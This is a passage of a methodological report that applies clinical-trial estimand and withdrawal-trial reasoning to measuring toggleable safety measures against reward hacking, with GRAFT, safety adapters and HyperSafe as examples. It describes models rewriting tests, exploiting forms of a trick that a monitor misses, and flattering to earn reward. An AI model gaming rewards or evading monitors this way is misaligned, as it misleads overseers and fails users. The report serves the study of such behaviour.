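An estimand should specify the prompts as carefully as the runs. Ward and colleagues also used GRAFT in supervised fine-tuning of a 32-billion-parameter model, on records of other models doing coding tasks, and tested it on 99 new tasks. When the prompt told the model to subvert the task, GRAFT's deployed model never hacked, while the control without routing hacked on about 80% of tasks. Without that instruction, both hacked on fewer than about 5%. These figures are rough because each method had only one training run, but the difference between the two models is about 80 percentage points or less than about 5, depending on which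 prompts the variable covers, and an estimand that mentions only "the hack rate" doesn't specify which.

### When a training run collapses

Two of the three ordinary-training runs in the Countdown-Code experiment collapsed, and the solve rate on puzzles without loopholes fell far below the starting model's. Such a collapse is an intercurrent event only if the treatment includes the training, because the collapse then happens during treatment. If the treatment is the toggle alone, the collapse comes before treatment starts and is a fact about the model, like a patient's age.

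A collapsed model still produces outputs, so it has a hack rate, but the rate means something different. If numerical errors left no working model, the rate would not exist, as with a patient who has died. If a disk failure destroyed a healthy model before testing, the rate would be missing data.

The way collapsed runs are handled changes the result. Suppose that one of three ordinary-training runs hacks on 40% of tasks and the other two collapse. The collapsed models might produce mostly nonsense and hack on only 10% of tasks, or they might do little except hack and do so on 85% of tasks. The deployed model hacks on 4% of tasks, and none of its runs collapse.

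| What the researchers do with collapsed runs | With/without contrast if they hack on 10% | With/without contrast if they hack on 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them | 20 − 4 = 16 points | 70 − 4 = 66 points |
| Exclude them | 40 − 4 = 36 points | 40 − 4 = 36 points |
| Score them as failing every task | 80 − 4 = 76 points | 80 − 4 = 76 points |

Keeping runs that produced broken models in the comparison is the treatment policy strategy. It measures how much the safety measure reduces hacking compared with deploying whatever model ordinary training produced, even a broken one. A model that produces nonsense rarely manages to hack, so this strategy can make ordinary training look safe.

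Scoring useless responses as failures is a composite strategy. It changes the variable to "hacks or is useless", so the 76 points no longer measure a reduction in hacking alone. That figure would suit a developer who wants a single number for how often a method fails users, but it would be misleading in a claim about safety.

Excluding patients after an event is usually a mistake in medicine. The patients who have the event on the drug tend to differ from those who have it on placebo, so the remaining groups are no longer comparable. Excluding collapsed training runs can be valid, because a developer can discard a collapsed model and start again with a new seed. "Train in the ordinary way, and restart whenever a run collapses" is a sensible treatment, and the model it yields always comes from a run that didn't collapse. The average over uncollapsed runs therefore estimates the right quantity,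 as long as the researchers define collapse in advance and apply the same definition to both methods. If two runs in three collapse, however, a developer needs three on average to get one usable model, which makes it hard to keep the training budget the same for both methods.

Ward and colleagues averaged over all three runs, which amounts to treatment policy. They give no results for individual runs on the transfer tests, but their standard errors limit how much excluding runs could change the result, since none of three values can lie more than two standard errors from their average. Applying that limit to each category of hack puts the one healthy run's hack rate between 51% and 80% on LeetCode and between 8% and 50% on HumanEval. Counting only that run would make the with/without contrast 41 to 70 points on LeetCode, instead of 53, and 7 to 49 points on HumanEval, instead of 28. GRAFT's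 advantage is sure to be large under either rule only on LeetCode.

The hacking itself may have caused the collapses. A model that earns its reward by rewriting the test gets little practice at arithmetic, and when half the puzzles had no loophole, ordinary training reached about the same solve rate as the other methods. If so, excluding the collapsed runs removes those in which ordinary training did the most damage. Excluding them is still right if the developer would notice the collapse and restart, but not if the developer watches only the reward, which a hacking model continues to earn.

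The remaining strategies are less useful here. A hypothetical strategy would need to specify how the collapse is prevented. Kahan and colleagues point out that patients in the dupilumab trial who stop because of headaches might have continued with a painkiller or on a lower dose, and the results could differ. Likewise, a lower learning rate and a penalty for drifting from the starting model would both prevent collapse, but with different hack rates. A while-on-treatment strategy would use the last copy saved before the collapse, which may have had much less time to learn hacking than the model it is compared with. A principal stratum strategy would include only seeds that collapse under neither method. A developer could look for these by running every seed both ways, but the two runs diverge after the first few updates, so sharing a seed does little to make them comparable.

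### Later events, and the three estimands in full

Customers may fine-tune a model after its release. A treatment policy estimand covers the harm from the models people end up using, fine-tuned or not, which is probably what a regulator cares about. A hypothetical estimand covers the harm that would occur if everyone used the model as released, and is more useful for comparing two training methods.

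The toggle may also be reversed, for example if an operator of a GRAM model mistakenly switches the virology module back on for an untrusted user. A composite strategy would count every such reversal as a failure, whether or not the user asked anything dangerous. Measuring harm only until the reversal would make a toggle that is easy to undo look better than it is. Whatever the strategy, the FDA wants trial reports to give the number and timing of each kind of event in each group, and the same figures would be informative for toggle reversals.

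With rules for these events, we can write out the estimands for the three contrasts. All three use the same variable, which is the percentage of attempts at a fixed set of new tasks that are hacks of any kind, counted without relying on the training monitor.

| Attribute | On/off | With/without | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Toggle on, compared with toggle off | Training change and toggle, compared with ordinary training on the same task and budget | Training change and toggle, compared with no further training |
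| Population | Usable models trained with the training change | Training runs from the starting model | Training runs from the starting model |
| Collapsed runs | Outside the population | Restart, under the same rule for both methods | Restart; the starting model cannot collapse |
| Later fine-tuning or reversal of the toggle | Hypothetical: neither happens | Hypothetical: neither happens | Hypothetical: neither happens |
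| Summary | Average rate with toggle off, minus average with it on | Average rate after ordinary training, minus average for deployed models | Starting model's rate, minus average for deployed models |

These choices are reasonable for comparing methods in a laboratory, but other purposes need different ones. A composite strategy for collapse would be a poor choice for the baseline column, because only one side of that comparison can collapse. Kahan and colleagues advise against composite strategies for events that affect only one group, since the outcome is then defined differently in each group.

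### The link to causal inference

The notation Y(*t*,*d*) comes from causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies what would happen under different actions. In the standard form, each patient has two potential outcomes, one with the drug and one without, and the difference between them is the drug's effect on that patient. Nobody can observe this difference, because each patient either gets the drug or doesn't. A trial can still estimate the average effect, because random assignment makes the groups comparable. The effect of a toggle is unusually easy to measure, because the developer can test the same model with it on and off and see both outcomes.

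Stensrud and Dukes (2021), in *Translating questions to estimands in randomized clinical trials with intercurrent events*, extend the notation to two treatments in sequence, with an event in between. This matches a training change, a possible collapse and a toggle. Let Y(*t*,*d*) now be the rate for a single run, E the average over runs, and S(*t*) = 0 if the run doesn't collapse. The on/off contrast among usable models is

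E[Y(1,0) | S(1) = 0] − E[Y(1,1) | S(1) = 0]

Stensrud and Dukes note that an expression of this form captures only the effect of the later treatment. Here, that is the toggle. Excluding collapsed runs does no damage, because the same runs appear on both sides. The corresponding with/without contrast is

E[Y(0,0) | S(0) = 0] − E[Y(1,1) | S(1) = 0]

The two sides now contain different runs, selected by different training methods. Comparing them shows the difference between two policies of restarting after a collapse, but not the effect of the method on any fixed set of runs. Such policies are examples of what Stensrud and Dukes call dynamic regimes, in which later decisions depend on earlier events.

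### Disputes about the framework

Stensrud and Dukes argue that researchers should start from a plain question and derive the estimand from it. Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026), in *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*, object that E9(R1) lists intercurrent events before specifying the treatment. They prefer to write the protocol of an ideal "target trial", including when patients should stop taking a drug. If the protocol calls for stopping after serious side effects, a patient who stops for that reason is following the treatment, but one who stops because he dislikes his doctor is not. Collapsed runs support their argument, because a collapse can be a fact about the population, a departure from the treatment or an expected step in it, and researchers can tell which only if the treatment is fully described.

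They also count four attributes in the guideline, because it lists treatment, population, variable and summary, and describes the strategies for handling intercurrent events separately. Drury and colleagues say readers need all five, including the strategies, to understand an effect. The number of attributes matters less than having a rule for each event.

Hernán and colleagues make a more serious criticism, that "while on treatment" describes what to do with data and is therefore an estimator rather than an estimand. But it can be an estimand, because Drury and colleagues had already defined it as a difference in potential outcomes, each taken at the time the patient would stop treatment. They concede that it is hard to interpret when patients stop at different rates in the two groups.

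Principal strata are the most controversial. Stensrud and Dukes object that nobody can observe who belongs to one, and that it may contain nobody. These objections are strong when the treatment influences the event, but weaker when it doesn't, because the same people then avoid the event on either treatment. Kahan and colleagues use a principal stratum in a trial of two ways of giving fluids during emergency bowel surgery, where some operations are cancelled before any fluid is given. A power cut that ends some training runs, whatever the method, would be similar.

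People who apply the guideline also have complaints about it. In December 2025, an industry working group asked ICH for official answers to common questions. In that request, *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials*, Fletcher, Wright and colleagues (2025) point out that the guideline calls an event "irrelevant" under treatment policy and then makes it part of the treatment. They ask whether intercurrent events can occur between assignment and the start of treatment, as when a manufacturer is late in producing a patient's cell therapy. They also report that some regulators agreed to a primary estimand in the protocol, then asked for another during the review and gave it more weight. This could easily happen with a toggled safety measure, because a developer who has trained all the models for a with/without contrast can calculate the other two with little extra work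 and report the largest most prominently.

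## What does a withdrawal trial show, and what can it not show?

In a withdrawal trial, all patients first take a drug, and researchers then take some of them off it at random. This is the closest medical equivalent to testing a model with its safety measure on and off, because everyone has the same treatment history. Such a trial can mislead in several ways, most of which have counterparts in the model test.

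### From open treatment to random withdrawal

In an ordinary placebo-controlled trial, some patients may go without an effective drug for months. Amery and Dony (1975), in *A clinical trial design avoiding undue placebo treatment*, proposed a way to shorten that time. All patients first take the drug openly for a set period. Those who improve then enter a double-blind phase, in which some stay on the drug and others switch to placebo, and neither they nor their doctors know who is taking which. This phase tests whether the earlier improvement was entirely a placebo effect. If it was, both groups should do equally well. Amery and Dony tried the design on a drug for angina (chest pain from a poor blood supply to the heart) and found that the improvement was not entirely a placebo effect.

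Withdrawal trials can be very small. The FDA's *Enrichment Strategies for Clinical Trials* (2019) describes a trial of nifedipine, a treatment for angina caused by spasms in the arteries, in 28 patients who were already taking the drug. Five of the 15 who switched to placebo had to leave the trial early, compared with none of the 13 who continued.

The design also suits cancer drugs that stop tumours from growing without shrinking them. If a tumour stays the same size during treatment, the drug may be working or the tumour may be a slow-growing one. Mukherjee, Sverdlov and colleagues (2025), in *Estimands for Randomized Discontinuation Designs in Oncology*, examine a trial of sorafenib in advanced kidney cancer that addressed this problem:

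1. The investigators enrolled 202 patients and gave all of them sorafenib for 12 weeks.
2. Patients whose tumours had shrunk by at least a quarter stayed on the drug, and those whose tumours had grown by at least a quarter stopped taking it.
3. The investigators randomly assigned the 65 patients in between, whose disease was stable, to continue with sorafenib (32 patients) or switch to placebo (33).
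4. After another 12 weeks, the cancer had not progressed in 50% of the sorafenib group and 18% of the placebo group.

Slow-growing tumours can't easily explain a gap of 32 percentage points, because random assignment should have spread them evenly between the groups. Sorafenib was evidently holding back the disease in many of these 65 patients.

### Why continuing a drug is different from starting it

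The 65 patients are about a third of those who started sorafenib. Mukherjee and colleagues explain that the treatment in this estimand is continuing the drug rather than starting it, and the population is people whose disease was stable after 12 weeks of taking it. Doctors can't identify that population before treatment begins. The result helps decide whether such a patient should stay on sorafenib, but a newly diagnosed patient has to decide whether to start it.

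A later trial randomised 903 patients from the start. According to *Sorafenib in the management of metastatic renal cell carcinoma*, the median time before the cancer progressed or the patient died was 5.5 months on sorafenib and 2.8 months on placebo, a gain of 2.7 months. In the withdrawal trial, the medians after randomisation were 24 weeks on sorafenib and 6 weeks on placebo, a gain of about four months. The disease progressed about twice as fast in the withdrawal trial's placebo patients as in the later trial's. Stopping sorafenib might speed up tumour growth, but this comparison is weak evidence for that because the two trials enrolled different patients and may have scanned them at different intervals.

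Even when stopping does no harm, the effects of starting and continuing can differ a great deal. Suppose that out of 100 patients, 30 do well only if they take a drug, 20 do well with or without it, and 50 do badly either way. A trial that randomises patients from the start finds that 50% do well on the drug and 20% on placebo, a difference of 30 points. A withdrawal trial randomises only the 50 who do well on the drug. All those who continue stay well, but only 20 in 50 of those who stop do, so the difference is 60 points. Half the patients reached the randomised phase, and half of 60 is 30, which suggests a general formula:

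effect of starting = share who respond × effect of continuing

This formula depends on three strong assumptions: that patients who respond keep responding, that the drug harms no one who would have done well without it, and that stopping the drug leaves patients as they would have been if they had never taken it.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows that a drug can increase deaths even among patients who seem to respond to it. According to the FDA, investigators gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, and randomised only those whose irregular beats fell by at least 70%. The drugs more than doubled mortality. Some patients had also died during the open phase, but those deaths were hard to interpret because everyone was on a drug. A trial that randomises only the survivors of an open phase cannot show whether the drug caused the deaths during it. In a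 follow-up trial of another drug, ethmosin, the investigators randomised the opening phase too, and counted 19 deaths on ethmosin and one on placebo.

### Rebound, withdrawal symptoms and carry-over

Rebound is a return of the original problem in a worse form than if the patient had never taken the drug. Withdrawal symptoms are effects of stopping the drug that may resemble the original illness but need not involve it. For example, anxiety and insomnia after stopping an antidepressant can look like a relapse of depression. Both effects make a drug look better than it is in a withdrawal trial, because the patients who stop taking it are worse off than if they had never been treated.

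Proton-pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid, provide unusually clear evidence of rebound. In *Proton-pump inhibitor therapy induces acid-related symptoms in healthy volunteers after withdrawal*, Reimer, Søndergaard and colleagues (2009) gave one group of healthy people esomeprazole for eight weeks and then placebo for four. The other group took placebo for all 12 weeks. In the last four weeks, 44% of the esomeprazole group had heartburn or similar symptoms, compared with 15% of the placebo group. The volunteers had no illness to relapse into, so the extra symptoms must have come from taking the drug and then stopping.

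*Rebound Acid Hypersecretion after Withdrawal of Long-Term Proton Pump Inhibitor (PPI) Treatment* (Namikawa and Björnsson, 2024) explains how this happens. When stomach acid falls, the body releases more of the hormone gastrin, which stimulates acid production. Over time, gastrin also increases the number of cells in the stomach lining that release histamine, which triggers other cells to make acid. The drug blocks the last step, so the extra capacity has little effect until the patient stops taking it. A second volunteer trial, with a different drug of the same class, also found symptoms in 44% of those who stopped. The evidence is less clear for patients. *Problems Associated with Deprescribing of Proton Pump Inhibitors* describes a study of people whose inflamed gullets had healed, in which heartburn did not become worse than before treatment.

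Carry-over is the opposite problem, in which a drug keeps working after patients stop taking it. In pain trials, researchers expect the benefit to fade once patients switch to placebo, as *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* explains. If the benefit lasts beyond the end of the trial, both groups will do well and the drug will appear useless. Carry-over can also hide a rebound. According to *The Enterochromaffin-like [ECL] Cell*, researchers at first believed proton-pump inhibitors caused no rebound, because they measured acid too soon. The drugs' lingering effect masks the rebound for about two weeks.

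Denosumab, a drug for osteoporosis, shows why rebound is hard to identify without an untreated group. *Vertebral Fractures After Discontinuation of Denosumab* (2018) reports 1.2 spinal fractures per 100 participant-years during treatment and 7.1 after it. The rate was 8.5 among people who had stopped taking placebo, so the sixfold rise brought the overall fracture risk back to roughly the untreated level. However, the drug may still cause a rebound in multiple fractures. Among people who had a fracture after stopping, 60.7% of the denosumab group had more than one, compared with 38.7% of the placebo group. There is also a biological reason to suspect a rebound, since bone breakdown temporarily rises above its original level after treatment ends. *Postmenopausal Osteoporosis* suggests that the precursors of bone-dissolving cells accumulate during treatment and become active when it stops.

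### The dispute over psychiatric drugs

The FDA calls withdrawal trials the standard way to show that psychiatric drugs prevent recurrent depression, psychosis and anxiety. In 15 antidepressant trials submitted to the agency, the relapse rate was about 20 percentage points lower in patients who stayed on the drug. *Discontinuation of antidepressants after remission with antidepressant medication in major depressive disorder*, a meta-analysis of other trials, reports similar results. Researchers agree that patients in these trials relapse more often after stopping, but they disagree about why.

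Critics argue that stopping a drug can itself cause a relapse. *Aripiprazole in the Maintenance Treatment of Bipolar Disorder* makes this argument about the antipsychotic aripiprazole. Abruptly stopping lithium and other psychiatric drugs can provoke a relapse in people with bipolar disorder, so a withdrawal trial might find more early relapses in the placebo group even if aripiprazole had no preventive effect. In the earlier made-up example, suppose that 20 of 100 patients do well with or without the drug, the other 80 do badly either way, and abrupt withdrawal would make half of the 20 ill. The drug helps nobody, but in a withdrawal trial among the 20, everyone who continues stays well and only half of those who stop do.

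The critics can also point to trials that keep patients in their original groups. According to *Methodological Flaws, Conflicts of Interest, and Scientific Fallacies*, a meta-analysis of such antidepressant trials lasting six to eight months found no difference between drug and placebo in remission or in the share of patients who stopped treatment. The paper also notes that withdrawal trials can't show how many of the same patients would have relapsed if they had recovered without a drug.

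The evidence on antipsychotics doesn't show that reducing the dose slowly prevents many relapses, as it should if abrupt withdrawal caused most of them. A 2026 letter, *Absolute Receptor Occupancy, Not Rate of Decline, Predicts Relapse*, cites a meta-analysis in which patients who stopped abruptly were 2.32 times as likely to relapse as those who continued, while patients who stopped gradually were 3.27 times as likely. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.093). The letter replies to a critic, Dr Horowitz, who had written that abrupt stopping was 2.42 times as likely to cause relapse as the slowest tapering. The letter suggests that his figure came from studies of dose reduction, in which the patients who reduced gradually ended up on doses that were still effective. Their low relapse rate is therefore weak evidence about what happens when patients stop a drug completely.

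Gradual withdrawal has not removed the effect in antidepressant trials either. *Do antidepressants change our interpretations of facial emotions?* describes the design of ANTLER, a trial of 478 patients who had taken antidepressants for more than two years and felt well enough to consider stopping. Those assigned to stop switched to placebo over eight weeks. Within a year, 56% of them had relapsed, compared with 39% of those who continued.

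These results make it unlikely that abruptness explains the whole difference, but they don't rule out a withdrawal effect that lasts longer than the taper. The result also depends on when researchers measure the outcome. A 2025 trial, *Early Dose Reduction or Discontinuation vs Maintenance Antipsychotics*, randomised 347 people who had recovered from a first psychotic episode. At 12 months, the odds of relapse were 2.84 times as high in those assigned to reduce or stop their medication, but from the third year onwards that group had better outcomes for symptoms and everyday functioning. The comparison is seriously limited because many patients did not follow their assignment, and 27% of the maintenance group had stopped completely by the end of the intervention period.

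Stopping these drugs probably raises the risk of relapse over the next year for many people who are well while taking them. We don't know how much of that increase comes from losing the drug's protection and how much from withdrawal, because people who have taken the drug may differ from people who never did, however slowly they taper.

### Separating lasting effects from temporary relief

A drug for a progressive disease may relieve symptoms while patients take it, or it may slow the disease itself. Either way, patients on the drug will be in better condition at the end of an ordinary trial. In the 1990s, Paul Leber, who headed the FDA division responsible for dementia drugs, proposed two trial designs to distinguish these effects in Alzheimer's disease.

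The first design adds a withdrawal phase to a placebo-controlled trial, during which the patients on the drug switch to placebo. If the drug only relieved symptoms, its benefit should disappear, but if it slowed the disease, these patients should stay ahead of those who took placebo throughout. The withdrawal phase must be long enough for any carry-over to end, and rebound could hide a lasting benefit. In the other design, now usually called a delayed start, the placebo group starts the drug partway through the trial. This avoids rebound because nobody stops taking the drug. If the late starters catch up with the early starters, the benefit was probably symptomatic. If they remain behind, the early months of treatment probably had a lasting effect.

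The ADAGIO trial, published in 2009, used a delayed start to test rasagiline in 1,176 people with early Parkinson's disease. Early starters took the drug for all 72 weeks, while late starters took a placebo for the first 36 weeks and the drug for the rest. On 1 mg a day, early starters' scores worsened by 2.8 points on a standard scale and late starters' by 4.2, which is the pattern a lasting effect would produce. On 2 mg a day, the figures were 3.5 and 3.1, so starting early brought no advantage. It is hard to see why a drug would slow the disease only at the lower dose, and in 2011 an FDA advisory committee voted against accepting the claim that rasagiline did.

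Similarly, with a toggled safety method, the toggle's own effect lasts only while it is on, but the training change may also have an effect that remains when the toggle is off. That lasting effect is Y(0,0) − Y(1,0). For GRAFT on LeetCode, it was about 23 points, although the difference in learning rates may account for some of that.

A delayed-start experiment could show whether it matters when GRAFT begins. A developer would train the RETAIN adapter alone in the ordinary way for 100 steps, then attach FORGET and use GRAFT for the next 100. They would then remove FORGET and test this model against one that used GRAFT for all 200 steps and also had FORGET removed. If the late-start model still hacked more, and extra GRAFT training didn't close the gap, RETAIN had probably learned some of the hacking early on, so removing FORGET didn't remove it. This result would be useful to a developer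 who discovers reward hacking halfway through a training run.

### Does a toggled model rebound?

With the toggle off, the GRAFT model hacked on up to 38% of Countdown puzzles. That rate was not unusually high compared with a model that had the same task training without GRAFT, since Ward and colleagues report that ordinary training made the model hack on most of its attempts. It looks like a strong rebound only when compared with the starting model, which hacked on 4.7% of puzzles.

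Reimer and colleagues compared healthy volunteers on esomeprazole with people who had taken placebo over the same 12 weeks, since symptoms can change over time for many reasons. The same test seems right for a model, with the ordinary-training model in place of the placebo group. The table applies this test to two drugs, the GRAFT result on LeetCode, and the invented coding model from the start of the report.

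| Case | Untreated, or ordinary training | After stopping, or toggle off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esomeprazole: volunteers with symptoms | 15% | 44% | +29 points |
| Denosumab: spinal fractures per 100 participant-years | 8.5 | 7.1 | −1.4 |
| GRAFT: hacks on LeetCode | 62.9% | 39.6% | −23.3 points |
| Invented coding model: hacks | 24% | 64% | +40 points |

A positive difference inflates the on/off contrast. By this measure, the invented model rebounds and the GRAFT model doesn't. The GRAFT result resembles what happened with denosumab, where the overall fracture rate rose sharply after treatment ended, but only to about the level in people who had never taken the drug.

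The causes are different, however. Esomeprazole causes rebound because the body adapts to it. The GRAFT model can't adapt to the removal of FORGET during its Countdown training, because FORGET is attached throughout. Hacking accumulates in FORGET because the training method puts it there. A closer parallel to esomeprazole would be a safety adapter that stays attached while a developer trains the rest of the model on tasks that reward hacking. The other parameters might learn to counteract the adapter. Removing it would then expose a stronger tendency to hack than ordinary training would have produced, so the adapter's measured benefit in an on/off test would include suppressing hacking that it had helped to create.

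### Choosing the models that respond best

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training and often train it with several random seeds. If they report only the checkpoint or seed with the largest on/off contrast, they are selecting responders.

The LeetCode hack rates of the eight GRAFT seeds varied widely only when the toggle was off. If those rates follow a normal distribution, the highest of eight will on average be about 1.4 standard deviations, or 21 points, above the mean. Choosing the seed with the largest contrast would therefore raise the reported contrast from about 30 points to about 51, with almost no gain for users. Ward and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging over all eight seeds. For inoculation prompting, a competing method, they report the strongest of several prompts, which probably makes GRAFT's advantage look smaller.

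It is more sensible to choose the checkpoint with the lowest hack rate in the deployed configuration, since users benefit if that rate is really lower. But some checkpoints will look good by chance. If ten checkpoints all have a true hack rate of 10%, and a developer tests each on a different sample of 100 prompts, the lowest measured rate will typically be about 5%. The developer therefore needs to test the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts. For a fair with/without contrast, the ordinary-training model should also be the best of ten checkpoints, chosen the same way.

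Mukherjee and colleagues report a related objection from Ghaemi and Selker, who argued that a withdrawal trial becomes circular if its outcome is the same measure used to select responders. They recommend using different measures for selection and outcome. The two were similar in the sorafenib trial, where both concerned tumour growth. A developer could select checkpoints by their hack rate on one set of tasks and report results on tasks of a different kind, which would also show whether the benefit extends beyond the tasks used for selection.

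### Where the analogy fails

A patient can't be on and off a drug at the same time. During a withdrawal trial, the illness may progress, patients may drop out, and the first treatment may affect the response to the second. An AI developer can avoid these problems by making two identical copies of a model, turning the safety measure on in only one, and giving both the same prompts. Because the copies are identical, the developer doesn't need to choose at random which one gets the measure. Whoever scores the outputs still shouldn't know which copy produced them, since that knowledge could bias the scores, as in a medical trial.

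Tapering is also pointless. Lowering a drug dose gradually gives a patient's body time to adjust, but a model with frozen parameters doesn't adjust. Running it for a month with a steering vector at half strength would leave it unchanged. Tapering could matter only if training continued during the taper.

Carry-over can still occur within a conversation. If an operator turns off a safety measure halfway through, the model still reads its earlier answers before writing the next one. A model that has just refused a request may refuse again partly because it reads its previous refusal. An agent that keeps notes can carry the influence into later sessions. Each test, whether the measure is on or off, should therefore start in a new conversation with any saved notes cleared.

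The more serious limitation is that both copies have been through the same training, so any effect it had on both states cancels out when the developer subtracts one hack rate from the other. In the invented example, the model hacks on 64% of tasks with the toggle off and 4% with it on. Suppose the monitor misses some hacks during training, and the part of the model that stays in use learns from them to hack on an extra 10% of tasks. The rates become 74% and 14%. The on/off contrast is still 60 points, but the with/without contrast falls from 20 to 10, and the baseline contrast falls from 6 to −4. The developer would not find the problem by testing the two copies on a million more prompts, just as a larger trial of the patients who survived an open phase would not reveal the deaths during it.

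Amery and Dony wanted to spare patients long periods on placebo, which is a good reason to accept a trial that can't measure the effect of starting a drug. That reason doesn't apply to AI models, because nobody suffers if a developer trains a model without the safety measure and keeps it in the laboratory. The main obstacle to a with/without comparison is therefore the cost of the extra training runs.

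## When can switching on and off replace a separate training run?

The on/off and with/without contrasts are equal exactly when Y(1,0) = Y(0,0), meaning that the model with the toggle off behaves like the model the developer would otherwise have shipped. In that case, the developer can test one model with the toggle on and off and skip the ordinary-training runs.

The model with its toggle off has to match the ordinary-training model on each thing the developer measures. It might hack exactly as often but solve far fewer problems, in which case the on/off comparison would give the right figure for hacking but the wrong one for usefulness.

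### Adding a component to a frozen model

The condition necessarily holds when a developer finishes training a model, freezes its parameters and then trains a removable component on top. Switching the component off restores the original network, so Y(1,0) equals Y(0,0).

Disentangled Safety Adapters, the method of Krishna and colleagues, work this way. A language model gives every possible next word or word fragment a score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The adapter reads the base model's activations and computes logits of its own, but it writes nothing back into the base model. The combined output is

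softmax[λ*z*(base) + (1 − λ)*z*(adapter)]

At λ = 1 the adapter's term disappears, leaving Zephyr-7B, an open model with no explicit safety training. Krishna and colleagues trained several adapters on human judgements of which answers are more helpful and less harmful. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores how specific and convincing a model's answers to forbidden requests are, and usefulness with MT-Bench, which tests conversation and instruction following.

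| Safety measure | Reduction in StrongREJECT score | MT-Bench score retained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety fine-tuning with LoRA | 93% | 90% |
| Small side network, λ = 0.4 | 45% | 91% |
| Retrained copy of the last two layers | 86% | 92% |
| Small side network, used only on prompts a classifier flags | 93% | 98% |
| Retrained copy of the last two layers, flagged prompts only | 83% | No discernible loss |

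All these percentages are relative to Zephyr-7B on its own. That is the right comparison for a developer who would otherwise have shipped Zephyr-7B unchanged, but a developer who cares about safety would more likely have fine-tuned it. The best adapter is about as safe as the fine-tuned model, since both cut the score by 93%, but it has 8 percentage points more MT-Bench performance. Finding this out required a separately trained LoRA model, because switching the adapter on and off only compares it with Zephyr-7B on its own.

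Measuring only harm can be misleading. An early version of the side network scored lower on StrongREJECT partly because it wrote so badly that its answers to forbidden requests were useless.

In HyperSafe, the off state is instead a model that fine-tuning has made less likely to refuse harmful requests. Aliev and colleagues started from two models that refused most such requests and fine-tuned each separately on 22 ordinary datasets, such as science questions and news classification. They then trained a second network, called a hypernetwork, to take a sample of any fine-tuned model's activations and generate a side network suited to that model. In each of three rounds, they trained the hypernetwork on 18 of the datasets and tested it on models fine-tuned on the other four. The table gives averages over the 12 test models based on LLaMA-3-8B. The first three columns show the percentage of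 harmful prompts from each of three benchmarks that got a harmful answer.

| Model | AdvBench | HEx-PHI | BeaverTails | Task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 47.7 |
| Fine-tuned, HyperSafe off | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.4 | 69.3 |
| Fine-tuned, then repaired with OneShot | 0.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 54.0 |
| Fine-tuned, HyperSafe on | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 68.5 |

"Off" here means the fine-tuned model, which is less safe than the model it came from. The on/off difference of 22 or 23 points is the right figure for a company that has already fine-tuned a model and is about to release it. A company that would otherwise have used OneShot, which retrains the model on a single safety example, gains at most 2.3 points of safety but keeps 14.5 points more accuracy. The measure lowers accuracy by 0.8 points on average, but by about 3.5 points each on news classification and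 on a set of general instructions.

Switching a safety component off can replace a separate training run only while the model stays frozen. If the developer trains the model further with the component attached, switching it off no longer gives the model that would have existed without it, and the unwanted behavior may rebound.

### When training used the removable part

If the removable part was attached during training, the rest of the model developed alongside it, so the model with that part switched off may not resemble an ordinarily trained one. It may be worse, as when a developer trains an adapter purely on an undesired trait, or better, as with GRAFT on LeetCode. Comparing the on and off states doesn't show which is the case.

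Useful skills can also end up in the part that the developer removes. The clearest evidence comes from six small experiments in which Ward and colleagues trained SmolLM2-135M, a model with only 135 million parameters. In each experiment, a trick earned extra reward on about half of the prompts, and the monitor missed some forms of the trick.

| Task | Trick that earns extra reward | Form the monitor misses |
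|---|---|---|
| Repeat a phrase once | Repeating it several times | Repeats with other words in between |
| Add two three-digit numbers | Adding "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite" | Any of these except "indeed" |
| Sort a list of numbers | Copying the list unsorted | Copies with commas or other text in between |
| Answer questions about objects | Adding the same four words | "Indeed" on its own |
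| Name the country a city is in | Adding the same four words | Any of these except "indeed" |
| Answer questions for a given persona | Adding flattering words | Any flattery without "beautiful" |

The tasks are too simple to resemble real training, but Ward and colleagues used the same adapters and learning rate for every method, so the learning rate can't distort the comparison the way it might have with the larger model. In the control without routing, the model still hacked in both detectable and undetectable ways. With routing, the deployed model hacked less than with any other method they tested. Most of that gain must come from routing, or from the anchor steps if the control left them out.

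Anchoring, which trains the model some of the time with FORGET detached, mattered much more here than on Countdown-Code. Without it, the deployed model's task performance fell to near zero in two of the six environments and below the starting model's in a third. But average hacking rates were about as low without anchoring as with it. A developer who measured only hacking would have seen the rate drop when FORGET was detached and approved two models that could barely perform their tasks.

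Testing usefulness with the toggle both off and on can help find the cause of such a failure. If the model does the task well with FORGET attached and badly without it, the skill depended on FORGET. If it does badly in both states, it probably never learned the skill. Ward and colleagues produced the second kind of failure in the sorting task by removing the instruction that made it obvious which prompts rewarded copying. The model copied every list, so it never produced a sorted one for training to reinforce, and GRAFT couldn't help.

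However, anchoring makes it harder to tell what produced the benefit. A fifth of the attempts in these experiments were anchor attempts, which used the same hackable tasks and penalized detected hacks, so the deployed model had received some ordinary reward-penalty training as well as GRAFT. In another set of runs, the anchor attempts used only prompts on which hacking earned nothing. GRAFT's deployed model never hacked, even with 16 ordinary attempts for every anchor attempt, but Ward and colleagues could not rule out that its better task performance came from the anchor attempts alone.

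GRAFT can also leave hacking in the deployed model. In the addition task, reversing which words the monitor detected made the deployed model hack about 60% of the time. FORGET evidently didn't generalize from the detected words to the others.

### Removing any part can do damage

The later layers of a network learn to use the outputs of the earlier layers. Disabling part of the network gives the later layers inputs that did not occur in training, and the model may get worse at a task that the disabled part had little to do with. As with a collapsed training run, this can look like a safety gain, because a damaged model may no longer be able to hack.

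The usual control is to disable a random part of the same size, but its results vary a great deal. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that, across several language models, disabling the 1% of units most involved in a grammatical rule lowered accuracy by 7.88% on average, while disabling random units lowered it by 5.82%. Nearly three-quarters of the apparent effect would therefore have occurred whichever units the researchers picked.

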